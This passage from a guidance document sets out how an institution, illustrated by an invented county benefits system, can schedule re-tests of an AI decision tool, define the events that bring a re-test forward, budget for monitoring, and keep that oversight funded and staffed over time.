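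In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification covers areas including a hospital's governance, data management and monitoring, but does not validate individual products.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, also encourages monitoring. But neither it nor the European authorities specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

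### Institutions with slower or hidden outcomes

Sepsis usually becomes apparent within hours or days, whereas a probation service that predicts reoffending within two years has to wait two years for the outcomes. The service can still use some of the hospitals' methods. For example, it can run a new version silently beside the old one and count how many people would move into or out of the high-risk group, which requires no outcomes. It can also compare the average predicted risk with the overall reoffending rate, as the VA could have done.

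If the service tested its two-year predictions against a quicker outcome, such as an arrest within three months, they could look more accurate than they are. At all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, the model was better at predicting sepsis in the next four hours than sepsis at any time during the stay. At Emory, the AUC was 0.86 for four hours and 0.76 for the whole stay. Arrests also depend partly on whom the police watch, much as the sepsis label depends on what doctors order.

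Hospitals can usually see what happens to patients the model did not flag, an advantage that other institutions often lack. An employer, for example, never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. To find good applicants its tool rejected, the employer would have to interview a random sample of the people rejected, without telling the interviewers that the tool had rejected them, and hire those who did well.

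## Setting re-test dates and the events that bring them forward

Nobody has established how often an institution should re-evaluate an AI system. Rao and colleagues list this among the open questions from NIST's workshops, along with what should prompt a new evaluation and when an institution can stop. One participant's impression was that third-party evaluations are "often one-off events". This is consistent with the case of Essex Police, which has published no outside test of the software its supplier changed after the Cambridge trial.

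The county therefore has to set its own deadline for the next test of its benefits system and list the events that would bring that test forward.

### Four ways to set the date

| Method | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Every 12 months | Easy to budget for, and easy for outsiders to check | Treats a system that changed ten times like one that never changed |
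| Risk tier | Every year for the riskiest systems, every two or three years for others | Puts the money where errors do most harm | Depends on an honest ranking |
| Number of decisions | Every 20,000 applications | Limits how many people an unnoticed fault can affect | A small office might wait for years |
| Events | After every new version | Tests the system when a fault is most likely | Misses slow changes, and events that nobody reports |

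New York's bias audit has a fixed interval of one year. To set intervals by risk tier instead, the county can reuse the part of its ranking rule that multiplies severity, people affected and staff reliance. The product was 36 for the child-protection tool, 27 for the benefits system and 9 for the parking chatbot. The county might test any system above 20 every year and the chatbot every two years.

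Scheduling re-tests by the number of decisions limits how many wrong recommendations a fault can cause before the next test. If a fault adds three percentage points to the error rate, testing every 20,000 applications limits the harm to about 600 extra wrong recommendations. The county handles 40,000 applications a year, so it would test every six months. But a neighbouring county with 2,000 a year would wait ten years, so this method also needs a maximum time between tests.

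Testing only after events is risky because the institution often depends on the supplier to report them, and because applicants can change gradually without any event. Most institutions will therefore also want to set a latest date for the next test. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for frontier developers, with periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The county's finding might read: "The false positive rate is 3% for version 4.2, at a threshold of 70, under the current income limits." If the supplier replaced version 4.2 after four months, that finding would lapse, even with eight months left before the scheduled test.

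### What older regimes require

FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, has some of the most detailed rules. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers in its three main classes to have an independent assessment at least once a year. These classes, B, C and D, were formerly called Low, Moderate and High, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). On the older of FedRAMP's two certification routes, the assessor must check more security controls each year in the higher classes, so riskier services get more thorough tests at the same interval.

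On that route, FedRAMP recommends assessing every control at once but doesn't require it. Assessors must cover a core list of controls every year, every control within three years, and any control with a negative finding in the next assessment. They must examine the security measures themselves, including code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots. The rules apply to existing certifications from January 1, 2027.

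The county could copy this rotation. Every year it would test criteria A and B, which cover wrongful refusals and the gap for applicants with an interpreter, plus anything that failed last time. It would repeat the staff exercise and check the results by age and sex at least once every three years.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes between assessments by how much they affect the service.

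| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | A normal software patch | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects customer data in a different way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the change |
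| Change of certification class | Moving from class C to class D | Get a new assessment |

Sorting changes this way avoids a review of every patch, but these categories would not suit the county. FedRAMP is mainly concerned with data security, so it can wait to be told about a new model until after it has been added. In a benefits system, a new model could change who is refused benefits. The provider also classifies its own changes, although it must keep records of how it did so and show them to FedRAMP on request.

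US bank regulators have moved away from fixed intervals. Under their 2011 guidance, in the federal deposit insurer's version (FDIC, 2024), banks were to review each model at least once a year, validate material changes, and generally repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval". The yearly review could simply confirm earlier work, so it did not always involve a new test. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the old text in April 2026, sets no interval. Instead, the timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

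The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says that the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, that it does not cover generative AI, and that supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it. This flexibility is easier to defend for a bank than for the county. A bank often loses its own money when a model is wrong, whereas the county saves money, at least at first, when its system wrongly refuses someone. The 2011 guidance warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. The county therefore has a greater need for a re-test date that it can't quietly move.

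AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires more frequent tests. Fin, a company that sells AI customer service agents, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* adds that third parties must test the agent's tool calls, meaning its use of other software, just as often. AIUC, the company behind the standard, was less specific in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, asking only that assurance be "subject to appropriate refresh".

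The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* also combine an independent audit at least every 12 months with assessments after significant changes. A year is a popular interval, probably because budgets and contracts run by the year, so its popularity is not evidence that faults develop at that pace.

### Calculating an interval

A simple formula can show whether a planned interval is roughly sensible. Suppose a test costs *C*, the institution tests every *T* years, failures arise at a rate of *r* a year, and an undetected failure does harm worth *L* a year. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. This gives:

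yearly cost = C ÷ T + r × L × T ÷ 2

A longer interval reduces the cost of testing and increases the cost of failures. The total is lowest when a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on tests as it added in harm, which happens when C ÷ T² = r × L ÷ 2. Solving for *T* gives:

T = √(2 × C ÷ (r × L))

Suppose a re-test costs $60,000, less than the county's first evaluation because the plan and analysis code already exist. If a failure arises every two years on average (r = 0.5) and does $480,000 of harm a year, the best interval is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.5 months. If monitoring catches three in four failures immediately, the tests need to find only one failure every eight years on average (r = 0.125), and the best interval doubles to 17 months.

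| Interval | Yearly cost of tests | Yearly total without monitoring | Yearly total with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $120,000 | $180,000 | $135,000 |
| 8.5 months | $85,000 | $170,000 | $106,000 |
| 12 months | $60,000 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| 17 months | $42,000 | $212,000 | $85,000 |
| 24 months | $30,000 | $270,000 | $90,000 |
| 36 months | $20,000 | $380,000 | $110,000 |

The last column excludes the cost of monitoring. The totals change slowly near the best interval, so a yearly test costs only about 6% more than the best choice in either case. This helps because nobody will know *r* or *L* precisely.

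A system that makes four times as many decisions does about four times as much harm when it fails, but by the square-root formula the institution should test it only twice as often. Cheaper tests justify shorter intervals. If an automated test cost $6,000 and found the same failures, the best interval without monitoring would be 2.7 months, close to AIUC-1's three. An automated test will usually find fewer failures, which is a reason to run cheap tests often and thorough ones less often.

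The formula simplifies by assuming that failures arise at a steady rate, that every test finds every failure, and that the institution repairs each one immediately. If a test has only an 80% chance of finding a failure, the best interval falls from 8.5 months to about seven. If results and repairs take four months, the delay adds $80,000 a year whatever the interval, so speeding up the test may be worth more than repeating it sooner. Failures also cluster after changes, so the county should not rely on scheduled tests alone. The failures that monitoring misses may be worse than average, because a fault that affects a small group can go unnoticed for a long time.

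The most important assumption is the value of *L*. If a failure raised the error rate from 5% to 8%, the county's 800 applications a week would produce about 1,250 extra wrong recommendations a year. A harm of $480,000 works out to about $385 for each one. Someone who loses a month's rent through a wrongful refusal might reasonably put the harm higher. At $3,000 per wrong recommendation, the best interval would be three months.

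The formula also gives the least protection to small groups. If a fault affected only 50 people a year, at $385 each, the best interval would be about three and a half years. Yet each of those people has the same right to a correct decision as anyone else. The applicants also bear the harm while the county pays for the test, so the county should not be free to accept more harm to them in order to save money on testing. The county can use the formula to show that an interval is too long even on a low estimate of the harm, but not to justify an interval longer than the limit for the system's risk tier. The county keeps the yearly test for the benefits system.

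### Which changes count

OMB counts an update to the AI, or a change in the conditions or context of its use, as a significant modification if it "meaningfully alters" the AI's impact. The European Commission's model clauses use a narrower term, "substantial modification", which covers only unplanned changes to the system itself. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment.

The same change can count under one definition and not the other. If the supplier retrains the model every year, as it planned from the start, this is not a substantial modification under the EU clauses, but it is a significant one under the US definition if it changes many recommendations. If the county starts using the unchanged software for housing benefit, the US definition clearly covers this, while the EU clauses are less clear because nobody has altered the system. The EU clauses also require the new assessment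 only when the supplier makes the modification. The US definition is therefore the better starting point for a deployer, but it doesn't specify how large a "meaningful" change is, so the county has to set numerical thresholds.

Whoever checks updates should compare each new version with the last fully tested version rather than the one just before it. Suppose the limit is a change in 2% of recommendations, and the supplier makes five updates that each change 1%. Each update is within the limit, but together they may change as many as 5% of recommendations from the version the evaluator tested.

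### Trigger events for the benefits system

A full re-test repeats the whole test plan on new cases, while a partial re-test covers only what the event that prompted it could have affected. The numbers below are invented, but an institution needs to define these events just as precisely, or it will argue about the definition when one happens.

| Event | Definition | Re-test | Result due | Use meanwhile |
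|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any update to the model | Run 1,000 stored applications and review every changed recommendation; full if more than 2% change | Before the switch | Old version stays in use |
| Changed threshold | Any move from 70 | Partial: recalculate A and B from stored scores | Before the change | Old threshold stays |
| New purpose | Any other benefit or decision | Full, for the new purpose | Before the new use begins | Continues for the old purpose only |
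| New population | A group grows from under 2% of applicants to over 5% | Partial: criterion A for that group | 3 months | A second caseworker checks refusals in that group |
| Monitoring alarm | 28 or more errors in the follow-up sample of 400 | Partial: the kind of case where errors rose | 30 days | A second caseworker checks every recommended refusal |
| Serious incident | One fault wrongly refuses 20 people, or someone loses a home or needs hospital care after a wrong refusal | Partial, on the cause; full if the fault is in the model | 10 working days; 3 months if full | Refusal recommendations off until the repair passes |
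| Complaints | 18 or more upheld in a month, when nine is normal | Partial: read the files and test any pattern | 30 days | Continues unless the files reveal a serious incident |
| New law | Any change to a rule that the system applies | Partial: 200 invented applications near the new limit | Before the law takes effect | Refusal recommendations off for affected applicants if the test is late |

The evaluator can test a changed threshold within a day because it kept the score for each of the 1,500 applications in the last evaluation. It can use those scores to count how many eligible people the system would have recommended refusing at a threshold of 65 or 75. The evaluator can't tell from the scores how caseworkers would react to more recommendations, so the county should track how often caseworkers overturn recommendations after the change. If the caseworkers' screen or procedure changes,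 the county should repeat the staff exercise but doesn't need to re-test the model.

The limits for alarms and complaints allow for chance. If the true error rate is still 5%, a sample of 400 will contain 28 or more errors about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 8%, a sample of that size will contain that many about 80% of the time. With nine upheld complaints in a normal month, chance alone would produce 18 or more about once in 16 years. If complaints really doubled, the county would probably pass the limit within two months. One newspaper article can also double complaints, so the re-test begins with reading the files.

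Unlike most events that bring a re-test forward, a new law takes effect on a date the county knows in advance. If the income limit rises from $2,000 to $2,200 a month, the evaluator can test invented applications with incomes above and below each figure and rerun the stored applications. If the recommendation changes for someone who earns $1,500, the update has altered something besides the income limit.

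Whether the system stays in use depends on who would suffer if it stopped. The county can switch off refusal recommendations because caseworkers can decide without them. After most events, it is safer to leave a hospital's deterioration alarm on and have nurses make extra checks, since patients could die if it were switched off.

A partial re-test should not postpone the next scheduled test. Otherwise a county could put off the full test indefinitely by running a partial one every few months.

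### A schedule for three years

The invented schedule below applies these rules to the benefits system. Month 0 is when version 4.2 passed its first evaluation.

| Month | Event | Test | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Version 4.2 meets every criterion | Full | Unchanged |
| 7 | A new income limit takes effect next month | Partial: 200 invented applications | Unchanged, once the update passes |
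| 12 | Scheduled date | Yearly: A and B on 1,500 new applications | Unchanged |
| 16 | Supplier gives notice that version 5.0 will replace 4.2 | 1,000 stored applications; 6% of recommendations change | 4.2 stays |
| 17–20 | Version 5.0 goes live for other customers | Full, including the staff exercise and results by age and sex | 4.2 stays until 5.0 passes |
| 27 | Confirmed alarm: more errors for self-employed applicants | Partial: 560 applications from self-employed people, after a repair | Second caseworker checks their refusals for a month |
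| 32 | Scheduled date, a year after the full test | Yearly: A and B, plus self-employed applicants again | Unchanged |
| 36 | Review of the schedule | None | Unchanged |

The partial test in month 27 is fairly large because a small one could not show whether the false positive rate is below the county's 5% limit. If 80% of the 560 applicants are eligible, the sample contains about 450 eligible people. If the true false positive rate is 3%, a sample of that size has an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit.

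The forced upgrade is the hardest part to schedule. The county's contract gives it 30 days' notice and another 90 days before the old version is withdrawn, or about 120 days in total. If the county asks for access on the day of the notice, the evaluator can run the stored applications by day 20. Labelling 1,500 new applications then takes about 1,000 hours, or nearly three full-time staff for ten weeks. Results could arrive around day 105, leaving two weeks for a decision.

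An institution without these contract rights may have to switch first and test afterwards. The county may have to do the same if the old version has a dangerous security flaw. FedRAMP allows emergency changes if the provider notifies the people concerned and completes the assessment afterwards. Until the results arrive, the county could apply the Federal Reserve's advice on unvalidated models by running version 5.0 with refusal recommendations switched off, or by having a second caseworker check every refusal.

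If version 5.0 fails, the county stays on 4.2 while the supplier repairs 5.0. If 4.2 is no longer available, caseworkers have to decide without recommendations. The schedule should include a plan for working without them, because otherwise the supplier will argue that the county has no alternative to the failed version.

### Keeping results comparable

The county should keep the sampling rule, the labelling instructions and the definition of an error the same from year to year, because otherwise the results can't be compared. If the law changes, caseworkers must relabel the stored applications under the new law, or correct recommendations will count as errors.

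The yearly tests use new cases because, as Brundage and colleagues say, audit criteria should be protected against gaming. Using the same applications every year would make comparison easiest, but it would also give the supplier a chance to learn the test. This could happen without dishonesty, since a supplier that trains its next version on customers' past cases may include the test cases without knowing which they are.

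The evaluator can have both by running the old and new versions on stored applications and on new ones. The stored set could come from the weekly monitoring sample, which caseworkers have already labelled. In the upgrade above, the error rates might look like this:

| | 1,000 stored applications | 1,500 new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2 | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Version 5.0 | 2.0% | 5.4% |

Version 5.0 appears to have cut errors by more than half on the stored applications, but it is no better than version 4.2 on new ones. Version 4.2 did about equally well on both sets, so the new applications are not harder in general. The most likely explanation is that the supplier trained version 5.0 on the stored applications or on the decisions about them. The county can still adopt version 5.0 if the system meets the criteria on new cases, but the county should ignore the claim of an improvement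 and ask the supplier how it used the county's data.

Running both versions on the same applications also makes better use of a small sample. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 1,000 applications, and the old version is right in 40 of those cases. The new version has made 20 more errors, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. If the evaluator had tested each version on a different 1,000 applications and found the same 20-error gap, with error rates of 5% and 7%, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

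On one planned day every six months, the county switches the system off and caseworkers decide about 160 applications by hand. These applications don't reach the supplier, so the county can keep them as a sealed test set for the next version. The set is too small to decide the main criteria, and the supplier will have seen the cases after one use, but a much worse result on it than on the stored applications would be a warning.

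Repeated testing will also produce some unclear results for a good system. If the benefits system has the same 3% false positive rate for applicants with and without an interpreter, each test has roughly an 8% chance of failing to prove that the gap is under three points. Over three tests, the chance of at least one such failure is about 22%. If the version and the rules have not changed since the previous test, the evaluator can combine the two samples to narrow the confidence interval by about 30%. The county should put this option in the test plan before the results arrive, so that nobody can add old data only when the new data are disappointing.

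## Approving and keeping the money and staff

The county's three-year schedule works only if the county can still pay an evaluator and spare its caseworkers in the third year. Institutions usually buy an AI system with project money, which has an end date and pays for something visible. Monitoring costs continue after the project team has left. In a good year, monitoring produces little more than a chart showing no change, so a finance officer who needs savings can cut it and hear no complaints for months.

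Practitioners at NIST's workshops described the same problem. Rao and colleagues report that several named the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" as a barrier, and that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of them. Suppliers have little incentive to build monitoring features that customers won't pay for. Attendees also found it hard to hire qualified experts or train existing staff, and one complained that it could take months to get a field study approved or for a new employee to start. These comments explain how monitoring gets neglected, but they don't show how often it happens.

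Incentives can work against monitoring even where people know the risk. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found no well-resourced maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions. Nearly all the experts knew that models can get worse, but their institutions feared being "left behind" and prioritized new tools. One expert had worked at a medical institution where a laboratory computer system gave wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues also argue that institutions can benefit from ignorance because they may escape liability for harm they never knew about. This is plausible but hard to prove from interviews.

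A monitoring team can protect its budget by recording the problems it catches, because a finance committee will understand a specific case more easily than a chart. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a note-writing tool at UW Health, a US health system. After a template change, the accuracy of the tool's diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%. Monitoring revealed the drop, and staff redesigned the template and retrained users.

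### What monitoring costs

Published cost figures are scarce and often incomplete. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, only 57% of which reported operating costs. *FLARE* (2026) estimates that one hospital AI system would cost about CAD 188,000 a year to run, roughly half for cloud computing and half for one engineer. The estimate includes no money for an outside evaluator or for clinicians to label cases.

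Automation can reduce some of the work. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) put manual monitoring of a set of forecasting models at 60 hours a month, or $3,883, about five times the cost of an automated scheme. But forecasts can be checked for free once the forecast date arrives, whereas the county has to pay caseworkers to find the right answer.

Even a large agency may not know what it spends on AI. Two units of the US tax agency put their AI costs at over $58 million in fiscal year 2024. According to GAO, the agency's estimates left out ongoing maintenance and some staff costs, and those staff costs alone could add more than 30%. *Paying for clinical AI* advises health systems to budget for validation, monitoring and oversight as well as the supplier's bill.

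The budget below does this for the county's benefits system, starting after the first evaluation. All prices are illustrative and ignore inflation.

| Item | Basis | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly labelling | 1,730 hours at $45 | $78,000 | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| Monitoring analyst | Half a post at $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Evaluator | $60,000 for a yearly test, $90,000 for a full one | $60,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
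| Caseworkers' time on re-tests | 1,000 hours at $45, plus 100 for the staff exercise in year 2 | $45,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| Logs and computing | $12,000 a year, plus $8,000 to set up | $20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Supplier's engineers | 50 hours at $200, beyond the 40 in the contract | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Reserve for triggered re-tests | Unspent money carries over | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
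| Total | | $303,000 | $330,000 | $295,000 |

The three-year total is $928,000, or about $7.70 for each of 120,000 applications. About 60% of it is the county's own staff time, which is easy to leave out because it never appears on an invoice.

The labelling budget assumes that the county's form, which shows caseworkers the most relevant documents first, has cut the time per file from 20 minutes to ten. At 200 files a week, labelling then takes about 1,730 hours a year, roughly one full-time post. If files still take 20 minutes, the county needs a second post and another $78,000 a year. To check whether faster labelling is also less accurate, the county mixes in ten files with settled labels each week. These add about 90 hours a year.

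Sharing the labelling among eight caseworkers, at about four hours a week each, is more robust than giving it all to one person. One person's habits would become the standard, and the work would stop when they left. However, a manager with a backlog will be tempted to take the caseworkers' hours back.

The yearly re-test uses two caseworkers and 20 minutes per file, as before. It costs about $105,000 including their time. The interval calculation in the previous section used only $60,000, and using the higher figure would lengthen the best interval by about a third. The county keeps its yearly limit anyway. It could save about 500 hours per test by letting the evaluator pick from the weekly sample, whose cases already have one label, but a labelling mistake could then affect both the monitoring and the test.

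The reserve would cover the partial re-tests in the three-year schedule. If those in months 7 and 16 cost $10,000 each and the larger one in month 27 cost $37,000, the county would have $33,000 left. A second full re-test after a serious incident would cost about $140,000, so the county must decide beforehand who would pay for it.

### What a smaller sample saves

A finance officer may suggest labelling 100 files a week instead of 200. That would save about 870 hours, or $39,000, a year. The control chart's alarm would then go off at 12 errors instead of 20.

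| | 200 files a week | 100 files a week |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling cost per year | $78,000 | $39,000 |
| Average time between false alarms | 375 weeks | about 235 weeks |
| Average wait if errors rise from 5% to 8% | 5.6 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| Extra wrong recommendations during that wait | 134 | 233 |

With the smaller sample, about 100 more wrong recommendations would get through per fault. If there is one fault every two years, the county would save $78,000 per fault, or nearly $800 for each extra wrong recommendation. Halving the sample looks sensible if each wrong recommendation does $385 of harm, the low estimate used earlier, but not if each does $3,000. The result is similar with the CUSUM chart. If the county ran it every two weeks on 200 files, the average wait would double from 3.7 weeks to 7.4.

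The smaller sample also weakens the checks on small groups, since only about 15 of the 100 files would come from applicants who need an interpreter. The finance committee should see both the saving and the longer wait before it chooses.

### Who proposes and who signs

Under OMB's memorandum M-25-21, the chief AI officer of a US federal agency advises the agency head and the chief financial officer on the resources needed to comply, and supports efforts to track AI spending. In larger agencies, a governance board coordinates AI work. An official at deputy secretary level chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for the budget, law, privacy and civil rights.

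These roles are sensible, but the chief AI officer can only advise on money. OMB tells agencies to allocate appropriate resources but does not require the chief financial officer to confirm that a monitoring budget exists before an official signs to accept the risk of a high-impact use. The county can close this gap by having the chief financial officer and that official sign the same document.

| Step | Who | What they put in writing |
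|---|---|---|
| Propose | Director of benefits | Why the county should keep the system, and what monitoring it needs |
| Estimate the cost | Monitoring analyst, with the finance office | Hours, fees and posts for three years |
| Review | Internal auditor | What the proposal leaves out |
| Confirm the money | Finance officer | Which budget pays for each line, and until when |
| Accept the risk | County's chief executive | That the remaining risk is acceptable with this monitoring |
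| Approve | Finance committee | The budget, and the date when approval ends |

The analyst works on monitoring and may overstate what monitoring needs, while the director may understate the cost in order to keep the system. The auditor should therefore compare the estimate with the hours the county spent on its last test.

The paper to the committee can be short, but it should contain:

- how many people the system affects, and the latest error rates with their confidence intervals
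- the full cost for three years, including staff time
- the name of each post holder and a deputy
- a cheaper option, with the extra time a fault would go unseen
- the cost of working without the system, and of leaving the supplier
- the events that would use the reserve, and who pays if it runs out

The fifth item is easy to overlook. Wang and Wang describe a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched a chatbot in December 2023 and closed it in February 2025 because few people used it and it overlapped with other systems. Nobody reported what closing it cost.

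In three Taiwanese hospitals, an AI tool for nursing handovers saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month. The researchers did not count the value of that time as a budget saving, because saved hours free up money only if the hospital pays for less overtime, needs fewer staff or treats more patients. A county that relies on savings like these to pay for monitoring may therefore not have the money.

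Several people will usually share the work. IHI, a health care improvement organisation, describes institutions that assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The county's equivalents would be a senior caseworker, the analyst and someone from IT. One of them must still be accountable for all of the work. An informatics specialist whom Owens and colleagues interviewed recommended copying US hospital laboratories, which must appoint a director as the single point of contact for testing and documenting their laboratory tests.

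### Letting an approval lapse

An approval procedure can be thorough at the start but leave later steps undefined. In Ontario, an AI project goes from its ministry to a steering committee for endorsement and then to a leadership council for approval. The last step is tracking, but the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the responsible ministry had not yet set any roles, guidelines or timelines for it.

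Older systems may never go through the procedure. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports that the Audit Office of New South Wales found that agencies had not assessed two systems under the state's AI framework because the systems predated it. The Audit Office wants agencies to complete all required assessments by 30 June 2027. An approval with an end date would have brought such systems back for review without an audit.

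The county could use this wording: "Approval ends after three years. It ends sooner if the finance officer reports that any line of the monitoring budget has no money and the committee does not restore the money or approve a smaller plan within 30 days. When approval ends, caseworkers switch off refusal recommendations until the committee approves the system again."

This means that whoever cuts the labelling post also has to explain why caseworkers have lost part of their system. The threat is credible only if the county can work without refusal recommendations, which is another reason for the planned switch-off days every six months. A hospital that can't safely switch off its deterioration alarm needs a different consequence. For example, its chief executive might have to sign a new acceptance of the risk every month and report it to the board.

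Federal agencies already have a weaker version of this rule. They must stop any high-impact use of AI that they no longer monitor, unless they get a waiver. But an agency can cut its monitoring substantially before it clearly violates that requirement.

Funding should also last as long as the approval. Every six months, staff at the US tax agency had to justify renewing a contract for a platform that supports several AI uses. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), in a joint audit with other European audit offices, found that progress on government AI stalls where funding, governance, skills and controls advance separately.

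### Where the money comes from

| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own budget | The department that benefits sees the full cost | The manager whose system is under test can cut the test |
| A central fund | The team running the system can't cut it, and departments can share specialists | One institution-wide cut can end all monitoring, and departments may treat tests as free |
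| A levy on each system | Income grows as the institution adds systems | Departments have a reason not to list a system, or to understate its risk |
| An account the supplier pays into and the institution controls | The money arrives with the contract | The supplier may raise its price, or delay payment after a bad result |
| Shared testing by several institutions | Splits the fixed costs and provides more cases | Local settings and staff habits still need local tests |

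The county can divide a levy among departments in proportion to their systems' scores under the earlier ranking rule. The benefits system, the child-protection tool and the parking chatbot scored 27, 36 and 9 for potential harm. To raise $600,000, the county would charge their departments $225,000, $300,000 and $75,000. Someone outside the three departments must set the scores, because each point costs a department more than $8,000.

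Two participants in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* thought that suppliers should compensate hospitals for valuable monitoring data, perhaps with a discount or paid research time. A discount protects the monitoring budget less well than a separate account, because the hospital can spend the savings on anything. With a separate account, the supplier pays a fixed sum when the contract begins, and the county chooses the evaluator and keeps the money whatever the result. The supplier will probably recover the payment through its price, so the main benefit of the account is that the money is hard to divert.

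Institutions save the most from shared testing when they use the same version of a system. If a re-test costs $60,000, and $40,000 of that is for planning and analysis that ten counties can share, each county pays $24,000 instead of $60,000. The remaining $20,000 covers each county's local data, and the counties can share the method and test cases but not the result. OMB tells federal agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance across government.

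A mixture of departmental and central funding would suit the county best. Labelling has to stay in the benefits department, because only its caseworkers can do the work, but the finance officer can protect those hours in the budget. A central fund that the internal auditor controls should cover the analyst, the evaluator and the reserve.

### Early signs of decay

Monitoring can weaken when staff leave, even if nobody decides to end it. The US tax agency's AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025. It suspended its quality reviews of the agency's AI inventory, and by May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. GAO found problems in 62 entries. The agency was under a hiring freeze and had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to replace those it had lost.

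Missing reports can also be mistaken for good news. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventories for 2021 to 2024, partly because officials believed they had nothing to list. But the agency was using at least one system that it should have listed.

The county can define its warning signs in advance, as it did with trigger events. These limits are invented.

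| Sign | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports | Two monthly reports in a row more than ten working days late | Internal auditor tells the finance committee |
| Missing labels | Fewer than 160 of the 200 files labelled in two weeks out of four | Director of benefits releases more caseworkers |
| Unread alarms | No written decision within six working days | Duty manager switches off refusal recommendations |
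| Vacant posts | Analyst's post empty for 30 days with no deputy working | Finance officer pays for a contractor |
| Repeated waivers | A second renewal of the same exemption from the monitoring plan | Finance committee decides, with the cost of compliance in front of it |

Missing labels are especially dangerous because they lower the error count on the chart, which makes the system look better. Suppose the true error rate has risen to 8%, but staff label only 120 files a week and the analyst leaves the alarm limit at 20 errors. The chance of an alarm falls from 18% a week to about 0.1%. The analyst should recalculate the limit each week from the number of files labelled, and show that number on the chart.

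The internal auditor can send a test alarm twice a year and time the response to find out whether anyone reads the alarms. Waivers need a limit because a temporary exemption can easily become permanent, and OMB's yearly recertification has no cap on renewals.

Staff turnover is harder to prevent. One person Owens and colleagues interviewed kept training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs. The county can at least have the deputy produce every third monthly report from the written instructions alone. If the deputy can't, the instructions need improving while the analyst is still there to help.

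### When the institution is small

Small institutions often object that evaluation and monitoring cost more than they are worth, and some of them would be right about the county's full plan. Its weekly monitoring costs about $150,000 a year for labelling, the analyst and the logs. Under the assumptions used earlier to set the test interval, it prevents about 230 wrong recommendations a year, at roughly $640 each. If the neighbouring county, which has 2,000 applications a year, copied the plan, it would prevent only about 11 a year, at more than $13,000 each.

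An error in a small county harms the people affected just as much as it would elsewhere, and nobody else is likely to notice it. One expert told Owens and colleagues that a model that works well at a large academic health system might fail unnoticed at a community care centre in southern Idaho. Small institutions need cheaper protection that suits their size.

With the same error rates, the small county's system would recommend about 400 refusals a year. A second caseworker could decide each of these cases without seeing the recommendation. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 130 hours and cost $6,000. This review would catch most wrongful refusals, including those a weekly sample would miss. It would not catch wrongful approvals, so the county should also check a few dozen approvals each year and join a shared test of the model.

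The county should then compare these costs with what the system saves. If it saves ten minutes on each of 2,000 applications, that is about 330 hours, worth $15,000. After the $6,000 for second checks, $9,000 remains to cover the licence and the county's share of testing. If those together cost more than that, the county would do better to go back to deciding applications by hand.
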